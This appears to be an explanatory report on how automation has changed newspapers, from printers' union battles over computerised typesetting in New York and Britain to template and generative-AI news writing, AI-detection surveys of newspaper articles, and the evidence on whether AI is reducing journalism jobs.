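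In New York, the printers' and journalists' unions quarrelled over which should bargain first. The Guild's contracts expired five weeks before those of the other unions, so the terms the journalists accepted became the pattern for the printers. Powers, the printers' leader, thought a weak white-collar union was setting his members' pay. Ending this arrangement was one of his main aims in the 1962–63 strike, and the settlement gave all the unions' contracts a common expiry date.

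The Guild tried to win the printers' protections for itself. In September 1965 it struck the Times and demanded the same veto over automation. After 25 days it settled for a promise, reported by Time, that it would keep jurisdiction over any jobs connected with the new machines. The Guild had also asked that its members' jobs be cut only when they left or retired, as the printers' jobs were. The Times would promise this only to full-time employees hired before 31 March 1965.

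The jurisdiction promise probably looked like a consolation prize. But when the editing terminals arrived, most of the jobs connected with them belonged to reporters and editors, and the printers' veto had become something to trade away. The Guild did not need to outbargain the printers to gain the work for its members, but it lacked their ability to demand compensation for the change.

### Warrington and Wapping

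The British case was harsher. Britain's print unions also controlled entry to their trade, and they kept most of the new typesetting systems out of national newspapers well into the 1980s. But the Employment Acts of 1980 and 1982 limited picketing largely to the strikers' own workplace and allowed employers to sue a union itself for unlawful action.

The first big test came in 1983 at Warrington, in north-west England, where Eddy Shah published free local newspapers. The National Graphical Association (NGA), the compositors' union, wanted a closed shop and sent mass pickets to his printing plant. When the union defied court orders to stop, the courts fined it heavily and seized its assets, and Shah kept publishing.

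In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its four national newspapers, including The Times and The Sun, to a plant it had secretly equipped at Wapping in east London. The print unions went on strike, and the company dismissed more than 5,000 strikers. Under the law at the time, strikers generally could not claim unfair dismissal if the employer had dismissed all of them. Members of the electricians' union helped to run the plant, and the company distributed the papers by road instead of by rail, since railway workers might have refused to carry them. The strike collapsed after about a year. The dismissed workers received some compensation but did not get their jobs back.

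The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how many jobs computers eliminated, because the employer dismissed all the strikers in one move, and many of them were clerical, distribution and pressroom workers. Technology made it possible to set the papers without compositors, but the other dismissals depended on the law, the secrecy and the ready supply of replacement labour.

Most of News International's journalists crossed the picket lines. The company had offered them a £2,000 rise and private health insurance for moving to Wapping. It later withdrew recognition from their own union, the National Union of Journalists (NUJ).

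Journalists on British provincial papers came to a similar end, though less dramatically. Noon (1989), in *New Technology and Industrial Relations in Provincial Newspapers*, used interviews, documents, observation and a questionnaire to find out whether the printers' power had passed to the journalists. Managers wanted "direct input", the British term for reporters and editors typing text straight into the typesetting system, and needed the journalists' agreement. NUJ branches negotiated detailed agreements with substantial pay rises. For a while it seemed that whoever controlled the keyboard would take over the printers' position.

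Journalists did not hold the printers' power for long. They, and especially the sub-editors who prepared stories for the page, could now halt production as quickly as the printers once had. But they couldn't control who entered the job, their union had weak discipline, and they did not think of themselves as a single group. Many also liked the new systems, which made their work more satisfying and added to their skills. Noon concludes that the journalists gained "latent power" but no overall control of the workplace.

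This is good evidence that the printers' strength had never come only from their place on the production line. When the keyboard moved to the newsroom, the staff there gained the ability to stop the paper, but not the printers' closed shop or solidarity.

### What the guarantees saved, and what they cost

Freeman calls the security that New York's printers and longshoremen achieved "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism". This seems fair for the people covered. Many were middle-aged and had served a six-year apprenticeship in a trade that was about to vanish, yet most were able to leave it on their own terms.

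Younger printers got nothing comparable. Vanity Fair points out that the 1974 contract stopped the union from bringing them into the composing rooms. But terminals, not the guarantee, eliminated the jobs they might have had, and it's hard to see what contract could have preserved a career in retyping for someone who was 20 in 1974. A union could have tried to secure a continuing share of the savings for retraining or for new members in other work. The New York local used its remaining power for its existing members, who were also the people who voted.

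The charge that the union held back technology is partly right. The New York Times first planned to computerise its typesetting in 1964 and finished in 1978, while the Los Angeles Times, which kept unions out, rushed to install computers in the early 1960s. But editing terminals, which produced the largest savings, spread only in the 1970s, so New York was perhaps only a few years late in adopting them.

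The printers' role in the closing of newspapers is harder to judge. Four of the seven New York dailies that stopped publishing in 1962 were gone by 1967. The Mirror closed in 1963. The Herald Tribune, the Journal-American and the World-Telegram merged in 1966, and the combined paper failed the next year. Tom Wolfe, then a Herald Tribune reporter, blamed a stubborn union leadership. Some evidence supports this view. When the Herald Tribune returned after the strike, it sold 92,000 fewer copies a day and had to double its price to ten cents. Its annual payroll rose by $1,262,000, an increase slightly larger than the amount all the New York publishers together had been spending on bogus and other reset type. Local television had meanwhile expanded its news programmes, and some readers never came back.

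However, New York had 19 dailies in the 1920s and had lost most of them before anyone there went on strike over computers. The Mirror was already losing money. Powers had deliberately not struck the Mirror or the Herald Tribune, but their publishers stopped printing them in support of the stronger papers. Competing dailies were disappearing from other American cities as well. The strike very likely hastened some of these closures, and the publishers share the blame for that. Resistance to computers probably had little to do with them, since the papers closed before the machines that would have saved them the most money existed.

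The printers could not preserve an organisation that depended on new members. Every retirement and buyout reduced the ITU's income and its ability to support a strike. In 1986 it merged into the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and by 2003 the CWA's printing section had fewer than half of the 45,000 members the ITU had brought. At the Washington Post, a few former printers stayed on in other jobs and joined the Newspaper Guild. The New York Times still had one printer from the 1974 agreement on its payroll in 2012.

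## How does software write news articles, and how many does it write?

For the first automated news articles, a journalist wrote template sentences in advance and software filled in the figures. Generative AI writes the sentences too, and newspapers have adopted it quickly. In the summer of 2025, about one in eleven articles on American newspaper websites contained text that a detection program attributed to AI.

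### Template-written stories

A template is an article with gaps in it, together with rules for filling them. One for a company's quarterly results might read:

> COMPANY on DAY reported a quarterly profit of PROFIT, or EARNINGS per share. The result VERDICT analysts' average forecast of FORECAST per share.

The software copies most of these values from a table of financial data. The table has no entry for VERDICT, so a rule supplies one: "beat" if earnings per share are above the forecast, "matched" if they are equal to it and "fell short of" if they are below. For an invented company, the result would be:

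> Acme Tools on Tuesday reported a quarterly profit of $60 million, or $1.20 per share. The result beat analysts' average forecast of $1.10 per share.

Real templates have more rules and several versions of each sentence, so that the stories don't all sound alike. Somebody does the journalist's work once, by deciding which facts matter and how to word them, and after that each additional article costs almost nothing. The method suits subjects that recur regularly in the same form, such as earnings, sports results, weather and house sales. It can't cover a city council vote unless someone first enters the council's decisions in a table.

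The Associated Press (AP), a news agency owned by American newspapers and broadcasters, began using templates for stories on company earnings in July 2014. Its reporters had been producing about 300 of these stories a quarter. With software from Automated Insights and figures from Zacks Investment Research, AP was soon publishing more than 3,000 a quarter. Editors checked every automated story at first, but by October 2014 most went out without anyone reading them first.

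AP reported that the automated stories had fewer errors than the handwritten ones. This is plausible, since software that copies a number from a table doesn't mistype it. The remaining errors tended to come from events nobody had written a rule for. In July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since the start of the year, although the value of an investor's holding had more than doubled. Netflix had just replaced each share with seven new ones. A price that doubles and is then divided by seven ends up at 29 per cent of its original level, which software without a rule for share splits treats as a 71 per cent fall.

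According to AP, nobody lost a job to the software, which freed about a fifth of the time reporters had spent covering earnings. Output rose tenfold without saving more time because reporters still wrote about the biggest companies, and most of the additional stories were about companies AP had never covered. AP would not have hired people to write those stories, so the software had few jobs to replace.

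Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu (2018), in *Capital Market Effects of Media Synthesis and Dissemination*, used stock market data to test whether anyone used the additional stories. AP had added companies to the system in stages, so they could compare companies that already had automated coverage with companies that did not yet have it. The stories contained only public information, but trading in a company's shares increased once AP began to cover it, and the shares became easier to buy and sell. Prices did not absorb the earnings news noticeably faster or slower. The stories seem to have reached investors who would otherwise have missed the announcement.

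Other organisations used templates wherever they had similar data. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a Washington Post program that posted scores and medal counts from the 2016 Olympics, and a Guardian Australia system, ReporterMate, that wrote up political donations. In Britain, the Press Association's RADAR service began in 2018 to produce local stories from official statistics. For example, a reporter who found a story in hospital waiting times wrote one template, and software turned it into a separate article for each area.

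### How generative AI writes

Generative AI needs neither a table nor sentences written in advance. A language model, the kind of generative AI that produces text, works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the instructions and the source material, computes a probability for every token that could come next, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again. If x is everything the newsroom supplies and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the article, the probability of the whole article is

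P(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Training on very large amounts of text sets these probabilities. The model can continue almost any text, so an editor can give it a few rough notes on the council meeting ("5–2 for rezoning Elm St, neighbours angry about traffic") and get back a readable article.

The same flexibility lets a language model add statements that its input doesn't support, which researchers call hallucinations. A template can print a wrong number, as in the Netflix story, but it can't add a sentence that no journalist wrote. News articles about angry neighbours usually quote one, so a model is likely to produce a quotation even when the notes contain none. Newer models hallucinate less, but nothing in the procedure limits the article to what is in x, so somebody has to compare the two. How easy that is depends on what the newsroom puts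 in.

### Rewriting published articles

In early 2026, McClatchy, a chain with papers in about 30 American markets, introduced a tool it calls the "content scaling agent". It runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and uses articles that McClatchy's reporters have already published as its source material. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* explains how the tool works, based on screenshots and accounts of a staff meeting in March.

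An editor enters the web address of one or more articles and selects up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool then writes a new version in the newspaper's house style. It can also write a bullet-point summary headed "What to Know", a script for a short video, or an explainer of 400 to 800 words with phrases chosen to do well on Google. McClatchy's instructions require a person to review the result before publication.

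On 9 April the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words about the supermarket chain Publix, which was considering removing the scales customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later the paper published a 212-word "What to Know" version with a note about AI and a link to the original. Other versions stay closer to the source. A union officer at the Sacramento Bee told CapRadio (2026) that a story about a change in the city's school district might reappear in slightly different form under another headline. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that editors can also combine several stories into a roundup.

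McClatchy's vice president of local news, Eric Nelson, gave staff this reason for using the tool: "We need more stories and we need more inventory." In publishing, inventory generally means space to sell to advertisers. The tool extends the old practice of exchange editors, who filled columns with other papers' stories, by producing more articles from McClatchy's own reporting.

The name on the article depends more on the newspaper's union contract than on how editors made the article. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, the rewritten story credits "reporting by" the original reporter and is labeled "produced with AI assistance". The Miami Herald's wording is "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter. At the Sacramento Bee, where reporters have used a contract right to withhold their names, a senior editor's name appears instead. At papers in Wichita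 and Raleigh, according to a McClatchy executive, reporters who had substantially reworked the AI draft put their own names on it without mentioning AI.

Readers therefore can't tell from the byline how much of an article a model wrote. McClatchy's policy, published on the Miami Herald's website, promised a clear notice at the start of any story on which AI had a substantial impact. TheWrap reports that in April 2026 the page disappeared from the site, and the tool stopped automatically adding an AI notice to explainers written for Google.

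USA Today Co., another chain, has put a chatbot called DeeperDive on its newspapers' websites. It too works from published articles, which it summarises for readers. At McClatchy, an editor is supposed to read each version before it appears. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) reports that DeeperDive's summaries reach readers without that step, and argues that this breaks the company's own rule of keeping a "human in the loop". The union is a party to the dispute, but an editor probably could not approve the chatbot's answers in advance if it writes them as readers ask.

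### Drafting from a reporter's notes

*In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes how Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer use AI to write first drafts. Reporters send their notes to Joshua Newman, an "AI rewrite specialist" who started in January 2026, and he uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into a story. Newman and the reporter then both check the draft, especially the quotations, which the newsroom has found the model is most likely to get wrong.

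The job's name comes from an older division of labour. For much of the twentieth century, reporters at big American papers telephoned their facts to a rewrite desk, where someone faster at the typewriter wrote the story. Cleveland's separation of reporting from writing is therefore less of a break with tradition than its critics suggest, but the person on the rewrite desk now checks and corrects sentences instead of writing them.

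Cleveland.com's editor, Chris Quinn, wants to give reporters more time for reporting, and says the aim is not to publish more articles or employ fewer journalists. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce as many stories a week as before and have gained a day for work outside the office. One of them, Hannah Drown, has used that time to sit at the kitchen tables of farmers affected by a proposed land deal. Atassi also said that no AI error had made it into print. These accounts come from the people running the experiment, about a month after it began, and nobody has yet compared the paper's stories from before and after the change.

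An earlier experiment led the newsroom to this. It had adopted AI tools that searched for possible stories, and they found so many that reporters spent more time typing than ever. Fast presses had the same effect on typesetting in the nineteenth century. Once a machine speeds up one step, the next slow step holds up production, and the publisher has a reason to automate that one too.

Stories from the Cleveland desk normally carry only the reporter's name, with no mention of AI. Quinn compares the model to a spreadsheet, which newspapers don't credit either. The comparison works for a calculation but less well for prose, because readers assume that the person named at the top chose the words.

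### Writing from documents and data

Cleveland's desk makes an exception to its byline rule when the reporter has only forwarded a press release or meeting transcript. The reporter then shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the company that owns the paper. The model works from the forwarded document, and the journalist may have contributed little more than the decision to use it.

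How hard an article is to check depends on its source. An editor can compare a rewritten article with the original, which another editor has already approved. Notes are incomplete, so often only the reporter who took them can say whether the draft is right. A press release or transcript is complete, so an editor can compare the article with it, but the document itself may be misleading, and no reporter has been there to find out.

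Press releases also bring AI-written text into newspapers. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48 per cent of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, about twice the share a year earlier. Reporters who don't use AI themselves may still copy a chief executive's quotation that a chatbot wrote.

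### One American article in eleven

Newspapers rarely publish figures on how much of their content AI writes, so the best evidence comes from AI detectors. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) started with 6,175 newspaper web addresses and kept the 1,528 papers whose sites had a working feed of new articles. About twice a week from 15 June to 15 September 2025, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each paper, for a total of 186,507.

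Russell and colleagues ran all of these articles through Pangram, a commercial program trained to tell AI text from human text. Pangram divides an article into segments, scores each one, and labels the article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Some of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the program. The company gives a false positive rate on news of 0.001 per cent, or one wrongly flagged article in 100,000. An outside test found 0.08 per cent. Russell and colleagues also checked the program on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five, or 0.1 per cent.

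Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the newspaper articles AI-generated and 3.9 per cent mixed, a total of 9.1 per cent, though the share varied widely.

| Articles | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
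| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| Owned by Boone Newsmedia or CherryRoad Media | Over 15% each |
| Owned by Hearst or Nash Holdings | Under 1% each |

Smaller papers used AI more than larger ones on average, mostly because a minority of them used it heavily. The average share was 8.5 per cent among the 750 smaller papers with known circulation and 5.0 per cent among the 24 larger ones, but the medians were closer, at 2.9 and 1.8 per cent. A rank-based test, which gives less weight to the heavy users, showed no significant difference.

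Ownership may affect a newspaper's use of AI more than size does, apparently because whoever runs a chain can introduce AI across dozens of papers at once or keep it out. At Boone Newsmedia, Pangram flagged 68 per cent of science and technology articles and 56 per cent of lifestyle and leisure articles. At CherryRoad, the flagged articles were concentrated in sport. At Advance, which owns Cleveland.com, they were concentrated in weather, where Pangram flagged 81 per cent of articles and the company discloses its use of AI.

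The weather figure fits the history of templates, since forecasts are regular and full of data. But weather made up less than 1 per cent of the articles and contributed about 0.2 of the 9.1 percentage points. Most of the flagged articles covered ordinary local news subjects.

Articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, made up about 5 per cent of the collection but about 16 per cent of the articles flagged. To test whether machine translation might have confused the detector, Russell and colleagues had a language model translate 300 English articles into twelve languages. Pangram's scores fell on average, which makes translation an unlikely explanation, though the researchers tried only one translation system.

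They also collected 44,803 opinion articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for news articles in the same three papers. Most of the flagged writers were guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists were almost never flagged.

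The study also followed ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost none of their articles from before ChatGPT, 16 per cent of those from 2023 and 40 per cent of those from 2025. For one reporter, the share in 2025 was 90 per cent. The ten are not typical, because the researchers chose them for their flagged articles, but their older work provides a check on the detector. If Pangram were mistaking a reporter's natural style for AI, it would have flagged the articles from 2019 too.

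### Disclosure and false claims

Newspapers rarely disclosed this use of AI to readers. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, Russell and colleagues found seven whose authors disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had policies on their websites that allowed AI under certain conditions, two had policies that prohibited it, and the other 186 had no public policy.

The study then manually fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in 5 of the others. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. One article, on the history of the newspaper that published it, said the paper came out in print five days a week, when it came out on only two.

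With samples of 100, the true rates could plausibly range from 32 to 51 per cent and from 2 to 11 per cent, so chance does not explain the gap. But AI may not explain all of it either. The two groups did not come from the same newspapers or cover the same events, and an understaffed paper may be more likely both to use AI and to publish mistakes. The comparison also left out mixed articles, in which a journalist had presumably done more of the work. It shows that newspapers were publishing AI text with many errors in 2025, but not what would happen to the error rate if a careful newsroom adopted the same tools. The models have also improved a good deal since then.

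Of the flagged articles that contained a quotation of more than 50 words, about three-quarters had at least one such quotation that Pangram classified as human. Many journalists were evidently reporting in the usual way and using a model to write the articles, much as Cleveland.com does openly. By contrast, at a site called Argonaut, even the reporters appeared to be invented, and Pangram labelled every article AI-generated.

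### What a detector can and cannot show

Suppose a detector catches a share s of AI articles and wrongly flags a share f of human ones. If p is the true share of AI articles, the share it flags is

q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The detector flagged 9.1 per cent of articles in American newspapers as AI-written. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human-written articles and misses no AI articles, the true share is 9.0 per cent, so false alarms hardly affect the total. Misses matter more. If the detector caught only 80 per cent of AI articles, with the same rate of false alarms, the true share would be 11.3 per cent.

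False alarms matter more where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged 0.7 per cent of news articles in the three national papers. If its false positive rate were 0.1 per cent, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong, compared with about one in ninety across the whole collection. That is a good reason not to accuse a reporter based on a single flag.

Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with a rival detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the AI articles (78 per cent) and 490 of the human ones (98 per cent). Because human articles are ten times as common in the whole collection, the two kinds of disagreement nearly cancel out. If mixed articles behave like the rest, GPTZero would label roughly 8.9 per cent of the collection AI-generated (0.78 × 9.1 + 0.02 × 90.9), close to Pangram's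 9.1 per cent. The near match is partly luck, but it suggests that detectors can give a fair estimate for newspapers as a group while they remain unreliable about particular articles.

Detectors have since improved. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), Pangram's newer version 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people and recognised 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated ones. General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 4 now do about as well.

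Even with better detectors, researchers still have to decide what should count as AI writing. In the test collections that Desai and colleagues used, an article counted as AI prose even if a reporter had only asked a model to tidy it up and the model had changed one word in fifty. Pangram applies the label only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so they left it out of the comparison on edited texts because no score would have been fair. Two surveys of the same newspapers could therefore report very different shares of AI writing without either detector making a mistake.

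Detectors can also mislabel passages in documents that mix human and AI writing. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an academic article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93 per cent human and put some of ChatGPT's passages in segments that it classed as human with high confidence. In another trial, unchanged sentences switched category when the text around them changed. These trials were small and don't measure an error rate, but they give reason not to rely much on the label for a single paragraph.

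A detector analyzes only the published text, so it can't show whether software drafted an article from a reporter's notes or rewrote a press release, or whether anyone checked the result. Some of the text it flags may not come from generative AI. In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that detectors also flagged weather forecasts and subscription notices that looked as if they had been produced from templates.

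### Counts from 2026 and from other countries

No count from 2026 is as broad as the one for the summer of 2025. The same team's tracker, AI News Audit (2025), now includes articles up to 12 June 2026 and uses a newer version of Pangram, but its headline figure of about 9 per cent still refers to the earlier batch. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 very recent news articles to test detectors on text that no model could have seen in training, and Pangram labelled only 812 of them human. The remaining 188 are not an estimate for newspapers in general, but they make it unlikely that AI writing has become rarer.

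*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites an analysis by the news site Straight Arrow News that put AI-generated content at up to 20 per cent of articles at two McClatchy papers, the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star. Some of that content may come from Trend Hunter, a McClatchy-owned company that produces AI-powered reports on consumer trends, rather than from the content scaling agent. *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (Patton, 2026) reports that the chain laid off as much as 30 per cent of the staff at some papers in September 2026. Those layoffs would raise the AI share even if the tool's output stayed the same.

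Estimates of how much of the web is AI-written vary widely with method. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 through an open version of Pangram and found significant signs of AI in 10 per cent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) puts the share at about one in four pages a month later. It also used an open Pangram detector, but corrected for the detector's errors and for differences between the sample and the web as a whole. The share can't have more than doubled in a month, so the gap must come mostly from the choice of pages and the corrections. The 9.1 per cent figure for newspapers has not been corrected in this way.

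Figures from outside the United States are scarce. Ansari and colleagues pooled about 16,800 opinion articles published between 2020 and 2024 by 25 American, British and Canadian outlets, and counted an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors agreed. After ChatGPT's release, the AI-written share rose about tenfold at local outlets and much less at major ones. But the local outlets were all American, so the result doesn't cover the British local press, and a tenfold rise from near zero can still leave a small share. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarises an older study of 15 million news articles, which found that by mid-2023 AI-generated articles had increased by 57 per cent on mainstream sites and by 474 per cent on sites known for misinformation. These increases could also amount to few articles if the starting numbers were low.

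The evidence for the Netherlands comes from interviews rather than counts. Dodds and colleagues interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers, who described a cautious approach in which newsrooms wrote their own guidelines, tried out tools to see whether they needed them, and kept a person in charge of the result. People who agree to discuss AI with researchers may be more careful than their colleagues. When Russell and colleagues wrote to ten American reporters with many flagged articles, none replied.

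All these counts weight every article equally, however many people read it. At McClatchy, AI's share of articles may differ greatly from its share of readership. In April 2026, soon after the chain introduced its content scaling agent, the tool wrote four of the company's five most popular articles, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

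## Is AI reducing the number of journalists?

American newspapers had lost nearly three-quarters of their jobs before generative AI was of much use to them. AI has probably eliminated some journalists' jobs since then, but those losses are easier to trace through falling website traffic than through software doing reporters' work.

### Newspaper jobs since 2005

Newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,550 in 2024, according to *The State of Local News 2025*, an annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Job losses were heaviest outside the newsroom.

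| Staff | 2005 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 75,000 | About 30,000 | −60% |
| Everyone else | About 290,000 | About 61,000 | −79% |
| Total | 365,460 | 91,550 | −75% |

The newsroom's share of the workforce therefore rose from a fifth to a third. Most of the lost jobs were in printing, delivery, advertising sales and administration. The newsroom figure includes editors and other staff as well as reporters. Federal statisticians define journalists more narrowly and counted nearly 42,000 across all media in 2024. Newspapers employed 29 per cent of them, or about 12,000 people, down from 71 per cent in 2005.

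Medill reports that total newspaper jobs fell 7 per cent from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 98,400 jobs in 2023. So roughly 267,000 of the 274,000 lost jobs had already gone by 2023, when newsrooms had barely begun to use ChatGPT.

The pace of the decline didn't obviously change afterwards. Newspapers lost an average of 7 per cent of their jobs a year from 2005 to 2023, and another 7 per cent the following year. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* (2026) uses a separate federal series with slightly lower totals, which shows a fall of 8 per cent, from 85,700 jobs in December 2024 to 78,800 in December 2025. Annual averages give a fall of 6.5 per cent.

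If AI had been replacing newspaper staff on a large scale by 2025, the decline in employment should have sped up, unless some other cause of job losses had eased. But a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed in these totals. If AI eliminated 1,000 newsroom jobs in a year, newsroom employment would fall by 3 per cent, but total newspaper employment would fall by only about 1 per cent. Printing plants that Gannett and other publishers closed or planned to close had employed nearly 600 people, and those closures had no obvious connection to AI.

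The figures for 2025 also don't cover early 2026, when the Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists and the owners of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette announced that it would close. In October, researchers discussing Medill's latest survey on the Local News Initiative's podcast *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) described a further fall in newspaper employment.

The number of journalists across all local media has also fallen. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) puts it at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, adjusted for part-time work, down from about 40 in 2002. The 2025 index gave 8.2, but the compilers have since changed their method, so the drop from 2025 may not be real.

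### McClatchy's layoffs

McClatchy laid off at least 90 union members on 10 September 2026, about six months after it introduced its content scaling agent. They worked at the 17 of its 30 newspapers that have unions. The figure excludes editors and any cuts at the other 13 papers.

Mills Rodrigo describes the effect on several newsrooms. The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. The News Tribune in Tacoma lost the reporter who covered both city hall and local schools. The Miami Herald laid off its city hall reporter, and its Spanish-language sister paper, El Nuevo Herald, lost its entire writing staff.

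The Fresno Bee laid off seven reporters and an editor. About a dozen people remain to cover California's fifth-largest city and the surrounding county, according to Weaver (2026) in *The Fresno Bee slashes almost 40% of newsroom amid national layoffs*.

Patton quotes a memo in which managers told staff that consumer revenue had fallen 41 per cent while spending on local news stayed flat. But when the Idaho union formally asked for the reason, the company replied that it was not an inability to pay wages.

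These statements are compatible, because a company may be able to pay its reporters and still decide that they don't bring in enough money. American labour law also gives employers a reason not to say they can't afford to pay, since a company that says so in bargaining may have to show the union its accounts. The reply to the Idaho union is therefore weak evidence that McClatchy was doing well, and even weaker evidence that AI was the real reason.

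The timing still looks suspicious, and Josh Tehee, who co-chairs the Fresno union, worries that the company wants AI to write the city's news. But the content scaling agent can't do the work of the people who left, because it rewrites articles that reporters have already published. A paper without a city hall reporter will soon have few city hall stories to rewrite. If McClatchy had simply been replacing people with the tool, it would have made more sense to cut staff who summarised and repackaged stories.

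AI may have had an indirect effect. The tool lets a newspaper fill its website with fewer original stories, and the articles it produces have been among McClatchy's most popular. An owner might well conclude from this that the chain could manage with fewer reporters. That is a guess about the managers' reasoning, but it would explain how a tool that depends on reporters could still reduce their number.

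The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co. also made severe cuts in late summer. This suggests the chains were responding at least partly to the same shortage of money. AI could still be a cause, since USA Today Co. uses it too. A fair test would need a similar chain that had not adopted AI, which may be hard to find by 2026.

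### Layoffs in which employers mentioned AI

The most explicit example comes from the German tabloid Bild, which told staff in June 2023 that it would part with people whose tasks AI or other automated processes could do. It expected to need fewer editors, proofreaders and page production staff, the newsroom jobs most similar to those in the old composing room.

More recently, employers have talked about AI and lost traffic together. Business Insider, an online publication with the same owner as Bild, laid off 21 per cent of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told staff that the company was committing fully to AI and had to be small enough to survive sharp falls in traffic. When the Washington Post made its cuts in February 2026, its executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that visits from search engines had fallen by nearly half in three years.

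In Britain, Reach, which owns the Mirror and many regional papers, announced 321 editorial redundancies in September 2025. Reach already had an AI tool that rewrote one title's articles for another, but it said the cuts were part of a move towards video and away from having several titles cover the same story.

An employer's explanation for job cuts isn't strong evidence of whether AI caused them. An executive may mention AI to impress investors, or leave it out to avoid conflict with a union.

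Other newspapers have adopted AI without cutting jobs. Cleveland.com created a job for an AI rewrite specialist, and the British publisher Newsquest had hired more than 30 "AI-assisted reporters" by 2025 to turn press releases and similar material into stories. The Miami Herald hired an AI-assisted reporter in 2025 to oversee machine-written articles, but a colleague told Mills Rodrigo in July 2026 that this person was now just reporting on property in the usual way. We can't tell from these cases how many journalists the companies would have employed without AI.

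Economists have been better able to separate AI's effect from other causes, though mostly for freelancers. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing-related occupations on the online marketplace Upwork got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less, relative to freelancers in work less exposed to AI. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that advertisements for the freelance work most exposed to AI fell by 21 per cent relative to more manual work, with the largest fall in writing. Clients usually give these freelancers the facts and pay for the wording, so the results are more relevant to Bild's production staff than to a city hall reporter.

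In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 11 Danish occupations, including journalism. They matched surveys of AI use with official records of pay and hours and found practically no effect on either. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time. All three studies cover models much weaker than those of 2026, so they are better evidence about the first years of generative AI than about what happens next.

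### How many more stories would newspapers need?

When the Linotype arrived, printers kept their jobs because newspapers wanted far more pages. For reporters to keep theirs as AI writes stories, there would need to be a similar increase in the number of stories that newspapers want and can pay for.

A hypothetical newsroom shows how large the increase would have to be. Its 20 reporters each work 40 hours a week and together produce 100 stories in that time, so each story takes 8 hours. Writing takes up 30 per cent of that, or 2.4 hours. If AI cuts writing time by two-thirds, each story takes 1.6 hours less, or 6.4 hours. Each reporter can then produce 25 per cent more stories (8 ÷ 6.4 = 1.25), and the publisher has three simple choices.

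| The publisher's choice | Reporters | Stories a week | Hours a week left for more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff | 16 | 100 | 0 |
| Publish more | 20 | 125 | 0 |
| Spend longer on each story | 20 | 100 | 160 |

More generally, if writing takes a share s of reporters' hours and AI removes a fraction r of it, output per reporter rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − sr).

The number of stories has to rise by the same factor to keep everyone busy. In the example, sr is 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.2. If AI did all the writing, sr would be 0.3, and a publisher that wanted no extra stories would still need 14 of its 20 reporters. Typesetters lacked this protection because retyping was almost all of their job.

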